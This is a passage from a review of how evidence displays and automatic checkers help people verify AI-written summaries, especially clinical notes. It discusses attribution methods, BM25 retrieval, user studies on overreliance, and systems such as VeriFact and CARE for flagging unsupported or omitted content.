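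| Method | Extra runs | Effect | Ranking accuracy | Top item is marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching vectors | 0 | 0.216 | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 72.1% | 65.7% |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.351 | 82.9% | 69.8% |

An effect of 0.351 means the average token became about 30% less likely. OmniTrace achieved 95% of leave-one-out's effect without any extra runs. It reached 96% on video and 77% on audio.

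These figures come from Qwen2.5-Omni, the model the researchers used to tune the method. With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, OmniTrace reached only about a quarter of leave-one-out's effect on documents. Giving each head its own weight raised this to 96%, but learning those weights required 32 runs for every training question. A company that changes its writing model would have to check the method again, and perhaps retrain it.

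Asking a model for its sources also takes little compute, but small models do it badly. Qwen2.5-Omni gave a time span in 120 of its answers about audio clips, and in 32 of them it repeated the example from the instructions.

### What influenced the model and what supports the statement

ContextCite had the largest effect in that comparison, but it ranked the evidence people had marked less accurately than simple vector matching did. The two results can differ because removing a passage shows whether it influenced the model, while people mark passages that support the answer. These are often the same passages, since a model that summarises correctly draws on the relevant text, but a passage can do one without the other.

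Part of a source text can influence a summary sentence without supporting it. In one conversation from the clinical work, a patient reported infertility and the doctor diagnosed a skin condition. The model's summary added that the condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which might explain the infertility. Nobody had mentioned the syndrome. The line about infertility probably influenced the added sentence, and an attention-based tool might well display that line, but it does not support the claim.

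A passage can also support a phrase without having influenced it. If a medication list and a clinic letter both give the warfarin dose, the model may take the dose only from the list. The letter is still good evidence for the dose, and it may be more reliable than the list.

A reviewer needs the passages that bear on whether the statement is true, even if the model didn't use them. This matters most when the model missed something. In the earlier chest-pain example, the line "No chest pain since the stent" may have had almost no influence on the summary. Even a perfect measure of influence would then leave out the line that corrects the summary, but a search for relevant text could find it.

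Influence is more useful to the system's developers, because it helps them work out how an error arose. It can also help a reviewer when the model has misread the correct passage. In one radiology report, the fluid around the right lung had decreased and the fluid around the left was unchanged. The summary called the fluid "stable or decreased". The model's attention was divided between the two source sentences, and a reviewer who saw both would notice that the summary had failed to distinguish the two lungs.

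Reading attention requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell hosted models do not usually provide. A hospital could instead run the finished summary and its source through an open model and use that model's attention. Tran and colleagues tested this kind of method on answers people had written about research papers, and it found the evidence somewhat better than prompting did, with an F-score of 55.4 against 50.1. The open model's attention does not show what influenced the original writer, but a reviewer does not need to know that. The method also works after a clinician rewrites a phrase, when the original model's attention record no longer matches the text.

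## Whether evidence helps people catch errors

A reviewer can have the right passage on screen and still approve a wrong statement. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to give people statements with known errors and count how many they catch. Two teams have done this, one with members of the public and the other with students. In both experiments, people worked faster with help. In one, people who saw passages from the source caught about as many errors as people who had the whole source, but in the other, highlights led people to accept more wrong answers.

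### The article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 American adults online. Each person checked 15 AI-generated answers, five on each of three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered the location of the study, the digital technology involved, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

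A small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote the answers, and all of them were correct. The researchers therefore prompted for plausible but incorrect versions and mixed these in, so about 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. For example, one article reports that feeding predators cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong version instead gives a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Some wrong answers were probably easier to spot, such as one that moved the study from Scotland to Alberta.

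Irons and colleagues divided people into three groups of 54. The article group could read and search the full text. The passage group saw only the three paragraphs that a keyword-ranking formula, BM25, scored highest for each answer. The explanation group saw only a language model's explanation of each answer.

The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. In fact, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the explanations too, and the researchers prompted it to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations.

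### How BM25 chooses passages

BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if few other passages contain it. Repeating a word adds less each time, and long passages score lower because they contain more words by chance. For each query word, the formula adds

IDF × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages contain it, then

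IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

In the ibuprofen visit, "paracetamol" occurs in one of the nine utterances and has an IDF of 1.90. "Heartburn" occurs in two (1.39) and "ibuprofen" in three (1.05). For the note's sentence "Heartburn from twice-daily ibuprofen; switch to paracetamol", the scores are:

| Utterance | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the switch) | ibuprofen, paracetamol | 2.95 |
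| 5 (the cause) | heartburn, ibuprofen | 2.32 |
| 6 (the sister) | heartburn | 1.26 |
| 4 (the dose) | ibuprofen | 0.72 |

The top three include the sister's heartburn and leave out the patient's dose, because "morning and night" shares no words with "twice-daily". Utterance 4 also loses points for its length.

A wrong query can still lead to the right passage. If the note says "switch to naproxen", the top three results are utterances 5, 6 and 9, so the reviewer sees that the doctor recommended paracetamol. Irons and colleagues also added the field name to each query, so a search for "Location of the study" and "Alberta, Canada" could find a paragraph about the study's location even if the article never mentions Alberta.

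### How many wrong answers people caught

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations by 45%. The differences in time are statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy are not (p = 0.08).

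Similar overall accuracy can hide very different mistakes. The accuracy A and acceptance rate R both include the right answers that people accepted. Accuracy also includes the wrong answers they caught, while acceptance includes the wrong answers they missed. If w is the share of answers that were wrong and d is the share of those that people caught, then

A − R = w × d − w × (1 − d)

so d = ½ + (A − R) ÷ 2w. For the passage group, this is ½ + (0.831 − 0.647) ÷ 0.6, or about 81%. The same method gives the rest of this table:

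| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers missed, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on wrong answers alone, and their results agree with this calculation. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, with a larger effect against the passage group. Their statistics imply that individuals within a group typically differed by about 26 percentage points, so the passage group's seven-point lead over the article group could easily be due to chance.

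People in the explanation group overrelied on the AI, accepting about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% in the article group. They were no less confident in their judgements. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did, although they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate and then become less critical.

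Since 70% of the answers were correct, Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate. The article group came close, at 71.5%, partly because its two kinds of mistake mostly offset each other. For every 100 answers, people wrongly accepted eight and wrongly rejected six. An acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether people accept the right answers.

The passage group rejected more correct answers than either of the other groups. Irons and colleagues speculate that people turned down answers they couldn't confirm from three paragraphs. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a similar problem among crowd workers who marked errors in short texts based on longer descriptions. Experts checked a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers had marked statements whose support they couldn't quickly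 find. Unlike the passage group, a clinician with the full transcript could look further before rejecting a statement, though this would take time.

The explanations were a harsh test of AI assistance because the model was prompted to justify the answer whether or not it was right. A stronger model with a neutral prompt would justify fewer wrong answers, but people would still have had only its explanation, with no source text to check it against.

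### Answers that combine several facts

The results were less encouraging for synthesised answers, which list or summarise several facts, so people could not check them against a single fact. Irons and colleagues classed the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions as synthesised answers, and the location and the technology as simple ones.

For simple answers, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, the article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passage group, but not quite significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). The explanation group accepted answers too often mainly when they were synthesised. The passage group accepted fewer synthesised answers than the article group did.

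This analysis was exploratory, but it is relevant because many summary sentences, like synthesised answers, combine several facts. Three paragraphs can leave out one of those facts. On the Wikipedia benchmark, more than a quarter of summary sentences needed four or more source sentences, and an extractor with a fixed limit on passages would often show too little evidence for them. The extractor could instead split each sentence into separate claims and find evidence for each, though this experiment did not test that design.

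### Highlights in a model's reasoning

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied highlights in chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its answer. They prompted models to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark where their working used those facts. The interface showed the marked text in colour, so readers could trace a step back to the question.

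Sixty-three students each judged ten responses to arithmetic problems and questions about short passages. The responses came from a pool of 120, half of them right and half wrong. One group saw the responses with highlights, and the other saw the same responses without highlights. Students had up to two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
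|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut students' time by nearly a quarter but raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 28% to 45%. If the published spreads are standard deviations across people and the groups were about equal in size, this 17-point increase has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 31 points. The gain of about 6 percentage points on right answers has an interval from −7 to 18, so there may have been no gain.

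The scoring rule may exaggerate both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect". This raised the student's score if the model was wrong and lowered it if the model was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. If this happened in an extra 10% of their checks, and they would otherwise have accepted half of those answers, the rule would account for five of the 17 points on wrong answers and nearly all of the gain on right ones.

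Some of the model's mistakes that students missed show why highlights can mislead. In one passage, the football player Garrett Hartley kicks field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". A student who checked the highlighted facts would have found both in the passage. To catch the error, the student had to read the text the model had not highlighted.

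In other cases, the highlights were correct but the response contained a reasoning error. One response gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, and highlighting the numbers doesn't help a reader notice the mistake.

### When highlights improve overall accuracy

The effect of highlights on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If that share is p, students' expected accuracy is

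with highlights: 84.48p + 54.83(1 − p)

without highlights: 78.82p + 72.21(1 − p)

Highlights gain 5.66 points on right answers and lose 17.38 on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy only when

p > 17.38 ÷ (17.38 + 5.66) ≈ 75%

Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate an average gain of 3.3 points across 17 collections of test questions, on most of which the models were right at least 80% of the time. But even above the break-even point, people miss more errors with highlights:

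| Model accuracy | Overall accuracy, highlights | Overall accuracy, no highlights | Errors missed per 1,000, highlights | Errors missed per 1,000, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 181 | 111 |
| 75% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 113 | 69 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 45 | 28 |
| 98.5% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 7 | 4 |

Highlights improve overall accuracy because people reject fewer right answers, so overall accuracy is a sensible goal only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed error. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would prevent about 51 false alarms per 1,000 answers but let through about 17 more errors, so they would be worthwhile only if a missed error were less than three times as bad as a false alarm. With a model that is right 98.5% of the time, close to the share of supported sentences that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, they would be worthwhile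 only if a missed error were less than about 21 times as bad. A clinician may spend a minute checking a false alarm against the transcript, while a missed dose error could injure a patient.

If only 1.5% of the answers in the CSIRO experiment had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been 97% with explanations, 91% with the full article and 84% with passages. The explanation group would have scored best despite missing most of the errors. A company that tests a checking tool therefore needs to report how many wrong statements people catch, not just the share of all statements they judge correctly.

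### Automating the search and automating the judgement

Irons and colleagues explain their results using earlier research on how people work with automated systems. Automation that gathers information often improves performance, but automation that makes or recommends a decision brings extra risks, because people pay less attention and know less about the situation when something goes wrong.

In the CSIRO experiment, people caught about twice as many wrong answers with passages as with explanations. One possible reason is that people still had to compare the passages BM25 found with the answer, whereas an explanation gave them a conclusion. But the explanation group also couldn't see the source text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being given a conclusion from the effect of having nothing to check it against. A fourth group with both passages and explanations would have helped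 to separate them.

The highlighting experiment is harder to reconcile with the distinction. The highlights marked relevant text and contained no explicit verdict, yet they made people accept more wrong answers. When a fact is highlighted in both the question and the answer, readers may assume that someone has already checked that the model used it correctly.

Another possible reason is that the highlights came from the model that wrote the answer. When the model missed the third field goal, it also did not highlight it. BM25 was not used to write the answers, so it was not especially likely to omit what the model had missed. The experiments also differed in subject, time limit and kinds of error, so neither explanation is certain.

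A tool can therefore cause overreliance even if it gives no verdict. Searching requires judging what is relevant, and a reader who looks only at the results depends on that judgement. This is another reason to search the source separately instead of relying on the writing model's attention.

A verdict may also do less harm when the evidence is beside it. The system in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* shows its verdict on each claim with its reasons and the source text. In a user study, people were faster and more accurate with its guided layouts than with a linear layout. The study compared layouts, so it is unclear how much the verdicts contributed.

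### Whether people open the evidence

In the passage and explanation groups, Irons and colleagues kept a participant's data on an article only if that person had opened the evidence for at least four of the article's five answers. The results therefore describe people who look at evidence, which many users don't do.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI system's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

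| What people saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Minutes spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their protection against wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers at high rates partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong without help.

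Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. When they had links but didn't open any, they answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Answers took about twice as long when people opened a link. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

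The links led to whole web pages, which people then had to search. An evidence span shown beside the statement removes the click and the search, so people would probably use it more often. But they might read it less carefully than a page they had chosen to open.

People overlook errors even when they don't need to search. Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave its population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 70% of these self-contradictory responses, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

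### Effects on trust and editing

Several studies of evidence displays measure what people think of an AI system instead of how many errors they catch. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI answer into claims, links each claim to evidence in research papers, and marks unsupported and omitted claims. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to revise one AI-written text of about 300 words, and revised another with an interface that linked sentences to source passages.

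PaperTrail's detailed links reduced trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people did not edit the text more. On a measure where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, not a significant difference. PaperTrail also scored lower for usability. More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one reported that this made them rely on the AI more.

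The amount of editing is only a rough measure of checking, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the errors participants caught. Participants may have made better edits with PaperTrail without making more of them. The result shows that people who become more suspicious of an AI system don't necessarily rewrite more of its text, particularly when short of time.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from June 2025. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about gardening, mathematics or medicine, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Some screenshots included source icons or a confidence rating, and some had neither.

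People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, though the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. The indicators had small effects, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence rating, switching it from low to high raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as making the answer correct did. Because people saw a screenshot and could not open the sources, the experiment measured first impressions and not the value of reading evidence.

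Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 regular AI users, and about 95% reported verifying its answers at least some of the time, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 61% of people never opened a link. Self-reports may overstate how much people check, though the two settings were different. In eight separate interviews, people tended to prefer designs with quoted excerpts over plain links because excerpts took less effort to check.

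### How closely the text follows its source

The wording of a summary also affects how hard it is to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems that answer questions, covering five degrees of paraphrase:

- Extractive output consists of passages copied from the sources.
- Quoted text joins exact quotations with a few linking words.
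- Paraphrased text rewords its sources but keeps all the information.
- Entailed text may also shorten or combine information, but adds nothing new.
- Abstractive text may add claims that have no citation.

People rated more abstractive answers up to 200% more useful. But the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. Someone checking an exact quotation only needs to make sure it isn't misleading out of context. For a paraphrase, they also have to judge whether the new wording means the same thing.

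Most summaries of medical visits and records need to condense their sources, so copying passages word for word would defeat their purpose. A note could still quote the source exactly for details where small changes matter most, such as doses and follow-up instructions. Evidence extraction would then be most useful for sentences that combine or reword several passages.

### What carries over to clinicians

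None of these experiments tested clinicians checking notes or records. Clinicians know which doses are plausible and often remember the visit. They are also responsible for the result, while the CSIRO participants had no stake in theirs. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals may be less inclined to accept a language model's explanation. But even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right less than half the time when the AI suggestion was wrong.

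The CSIRO experiment is probably a poor guide to how much time clinicians would save, because its participants were checking short articles. Someone who has to search a long patient record could save much more. Passages reduced the time per answer by 28% in the experiment, while a clinician in Mani and colleagues' trial estimated a cut from five minutes to one.

BM25 may also work less well on medical conversations than on news articles. In Mani and colleagues' tests, it found less than half as much of the marked text as the trained extractors did. A clinician would therefore need a trained extractor to get passages as useful as those in the CSIRO study, and even then some of the evidence would be missing.

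The largest difference between these experiments and clinical use may be the error rate. In the experiments that counted errors, between 30% and 50% of the answers were wrong, whereas Asgari and colleagues found one unsupported sentence in every 68. A clinician who has approved dozens of accurate sentences has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If people become less careful as errors become rarer, clinicians would catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in these experiments.

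The danger of explanations and highlights seems more likely to carry over to clinicians, because they are busy and have even more reason to accept a convenient answer. Until someone tests this, a cautious design would show the source text beside the statement, include passages that conflict with it, and withhold any automatic verdict until the clinician has made a judgement.

A clinical trial would need fairly few notes to detect a large harmful effect. Suppose clinicians catch 74% of errors without help, as the article group did, and a tool reduces this to 41%. A trial would need about 75 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that errors are as common as in Asgari and colleagues' notes and that each is caught or missed independently. To detect an improvement from 74% to 81%, it would need about 1,300 notes in each group, or fewer if the researchers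 planted extra errors.

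## Automatic flags for unsupported and omitted content

An evidence span can only show text that exists. If the note says "no clubbing or cyanosis" but nobody mentioned either, the transcript has no line to highlight. If the doctor told the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and the note leaves this out, the note has no sentence to click.

Some systems use a language model to compare the summary with the source and flag summary statements that lack support, or source passages that the summary should have included. The model then makes some of the judgments that Mani and colleagues leave to people. Mani and colleagues accept that automatic scores for factual accuracy are useful, but argue that they cannot replace human spot-checks.

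### Checking each statement against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that checks the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. It works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, splits the summary into simple statements.
2. The software splits the patient's other notes into simple facts in the same way and stores them as vectors.
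3. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 facts from the record using a dual encoder and word matching, and a cross-encoder then ranks them.
4. Llama reads the statement with those facts and chooses "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

For example, one AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The retrieved facts showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards, so the verdict was "Not Supported". The same summary stated that the patient arrived with vomiting. None of the retrieved facts mentioned this, so the verdict was "Not Addressed".

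"Not Addressed" is the right label for an absent finding, but it is hard to establish. Llama receives at most 50 facts from a record that may contain thousands, so it cannot distinguish a fact the record lacks from one the search missed. Retrieving more facts improved the results, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50, the most the team's hardware allowed. VeriFact also tended to assign "Not Supported" where clinicians assigned "Not Addressed". In the version that Chung and colleagues analysed most closely, it labelled no sentence from the AI-written summaries "Not Addressed".

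A visit transcript is short enough for a model to read in full, so the model doesn't have to search for relevant passages first. But an entry can be correct even if nothing in the transcript supports it. A doctor may check a patient's fingers for clubbing, see none and say nothing. Doctors can't do this over the telephone, yet two of the three scribes in the audit recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. A flag can alert the clinician that clubbing is missing from the transcript, but the clinician then has to remember whether they looked for it.

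Splitting a summary into statements can also create mistakes. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. One of the statements Llama produced from this was that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

### What 92.7% agreement means

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians, all of them authors of the study, labelled 13,290 statements from AI-written and human-written summaries of 100 patients' stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the correct answer. Further clinicians settled the cases where all three had disagreed. These are the results for the AI-written summaries:

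| Unit checked | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. Fox and colleagues report that a later version of the study raised VeriFact's best figure to 93.2%.

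A majority label is also easier to agree with than one person's label, because voting removes some individual mistakes. Suppose there are only two labels and clinicians make mistakes independently. If two clinicians agree on 84.7% of sentences, the chance p that each one is right satisfies

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.847

so p is about 0.917. A fourth clinician of the same ability would then agree with the majority of the other three about 90% of the time. For simple claims, the same calculation gives about 93%, which is higher than VeriFact's 88.8%. On these assumptions, VeriFact is slightly better than a typical clinician at checking sentences and slightly worse at checking claims. The effect of voting is probably smaller in practice, because some statements are hard for everyone.

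When errors are rare, high agreement is also weak evidence that a system catches them. At the error rate Asgari and colleagues found, a program that approved every sentence would be right 98.5% of the time and catch no errors. Suppose a useful checker catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. In 1,000 sentences, it would catch 12 of the 15 errors and raise 49 false alarms. Only about one flag in five would be correct, and the checker's accuracy would be 94.8%, lower than that of the program that approves everything.

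Clinicians often disagree about which statements are unsupported. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time on AI-written claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported". When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the three clinicians rarely all gave a claim that label. A system that flags unsupported claims therefore has no firm standard to meet.

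VeriFact did worse on summaries written by people, with agreement of about 79% even when the two negative labels were combined. The doctors who wrote those summaries knew things that were not in the notes available to the software. A clinician could trigger a flag for the same reason by adding something learned at the bedside to an AI-written draft.

### Why a model overlooks what is missing

VeriFact starts from the statements in the summary, so it cannot find omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also audited the three scribes, tested whether a language model can find them when given the transcript and the note and asked if anything important is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they report that models detect added or altered facts well but do little better than chance on omissions.

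Fox and colleagues needed notes with a known omission for their test. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from their transcripts. So the team repaired these notes and made copies with one error each. Their main test set has 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with a fact added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because a note can state the same fact in several places. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks.

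A model scored each flawed note and its corrected version separately. The results are the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Across eight versions of the instructions, this share ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The checker that Composo, the team's employer, uses in its product scored 0.89 and 0.52, respectively.

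Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the model can search the transcript for an invented examination, but a missing allergy leaves no text in the note to search for. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and having software optimise the prompt all failed to make omission detection usable. The choice of model made more difference. With one set of instructions, a Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of complete ones.

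A better approach is to replace the open question with many specific ones. The model lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. This is evidence extraction in reverse, with a source fact as the query and the note as the text to search. Fox and colleagues built one system that does this in separate steps and another that does it in a single call, with a model that has room to reason before answering:

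| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best general prompt with a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two rows may slightly overstate performance because the team chose their flagging rules after the run. Both methods still miss most omissions. In the trial by Taylor and colleagues, physicians reported omissions in 18% of their notes. At that rate, among 1,000 notes, the single call would flag about 66 of the 180 with an omission and 51 of the 820 without one. The separate steps would flag about 44 and 22, respectively. The separate steps cost roughly ten times as much, but each flag identifies the missing fact, so the reviewer knows what to look for.

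Both methods fail when an omitted fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusion. A colleague who reads only the examination section would miss it.

People seem to have a different weakness, in that they miss most factual errors as well as most omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of each type.

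### Choosing which sentences to show

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that checks one sentence at a time for both kinds of error. It lets a hospital decide in advance how many missed errors to tolerate. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, rates each sentence five times on a three-level scale worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the software averages the ratings. This produces three kinds of score:

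- Support is how well the source backs up a summary sentence.
- Importance is how much a source sentence belongs in the summary.
- Coverage is how fully the summary already includes a source sentence.

CARE flags a summary sentence in red if its support score is no higher than a threshold λ. It highlights a source sentence in blue if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage (1 minus its coverage) is at least γ. In one example, CARE flagged 6 of 33 summary sentences, including the only two that were unsupported. It also highlighted 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation, including both omissions, one of which was the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems.

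To set the thresholds, a hospital needs calibration documents, which are examples with the errors already marked. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 mark them, using a human-written summary of each document as a guide to what was important, but these summaries have gaps. One of the five collections they used is ACI-Bench, a public set of visit transcripts and notes. Fox and colleagues audited 45 of its notes and found an average of 7.1 material discrepancies per note. If the human author forgot a fact, GPT-5 may not have counted it as an omission.

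CARE uses a separate procedure, or controller, for each kind of error. The controller for unsupported statements counts a document as a failure if even one unsupported sentence has no flag. Suppose there are n calibration documents and a share R of them fail at a given threshold. The controller picks the smallest λ for which

(nR + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

The added 1 treats the next document as a failure, as a precaution. With 86 calibration documents, up to 12 can fail. The researchers chose the limit of 0.15, and a hospital could set a stricter one.

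A long record can have dozens of omissions, so the second controller measures the share that CARE fails to highlight:

L = omissions not highlighted ÷ all omissions

If a note leaves out four important facts and CARE highlights three of them, the loss L is 0.25. A document with no omissions has a loss of 0. The controller is designed to keep the average loss at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence.

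A source sentence is flagged only if it passes both the importance and the non-coverage thresholds, so either threshold can exclude a real omission. Suppose the importance threshold excludes 15 out of 100 omissions, which just meets the target. If a non-coverage threshold then excludes 20 of the remaining 85, the total rises to 35. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and added an uncalibrated second one, the average loss ranged from 19% to 50% across the five collections.

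CARE therefore tests the thresholds in pairs. Each threshold can take 21 values, which makes 441 pairs. With so many pairs, some could meet the target on the calibration documents by luck. To limit this risk, the software tests the pairs in a fixed order, starting with low thresholds that highlight a lot of text, and stops at the first pair it cannot show to be safe. It can approve an unsafe pair only if it passes the first unsafe pair in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. From the approved pairs, it picks the one that highlights the fewest sentences.

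This procedure needs at least 19 calibration documents. Even if none of the n documents has a missed omission, the test's error probability is 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 19. With fewer, CARE highlights the entire source.

### What the guarantee covers

The average rates of missed errors stayed within the 15% target on all five collections. But the guarantee applies only to the average over many documents similar to the calibration set, and only to what GPT-5 counts as an error. CARE can also meet the guarantee with a poor scoring model by flagging everything. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, CARE flagged every summary sentence in both collections they tried.

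Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they marked as unsupported. Results for omissions in visit notes were less consistent, with an average loss of 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. These figures come from only 15 visits, but they suggest that a hospital's target depends on whose idea of an important omission it uses.

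### How much text is left to read

CARE leaves few summary sentences to check but often a great deal of source text:

| Source | Average source sentences | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences highlighted | Documents with a hidden omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 1.2 (24.4%) | 2.1 (26.4%) | 2.6% |
| Visit transcripts | 52 | 3.7 (13.7%) | 15.2 (29.3%) | 11.9% |
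| Hospital discharge notes | 115 | 2.3 (13.5%) | 71.4 (62.0%) | 63.0% |
| Research articles | 169 | 1.0 (7.7%) | 122.4 (72.2%) | 55.9% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 8.1 (22.6%) | 235.8 (65.7%) | 93.6% |

At 15 words per sentence and 238 words a minute, reading all the notes from a hospital stay would take about 23 minutes, and reading only the highlighted sentences would take 15. After those 15 minutes, at least one omission would still be undetected in 94% of cases. About 19% of the highlighted sentences repeat something highlighted earlier in the same record, so hiding the repeats could save nearly three more minutes.

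Most of the text that CARE highlights is unnecessary. GPT-5 marked 15% of the source sentences as omissions in the 16 discharge notes that the clinicians also labelled. A perfect scorer could therefore meet the target by highlighting about 13% of the text, whereas CARE highlights 62%. If those 16 notes are typical, fewer than one in four highlighted sentences is an omission. Better scoring could reduce the workload far more than a more lenient target would.

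The small number of flagged sentences in the table also depends on the model that wrote the summaries, Llama 3.3 70B. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote them, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of the sentences to meet the same target on visit transcripts and discharge notes. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that GPT-5-mini rates as only partly supported.

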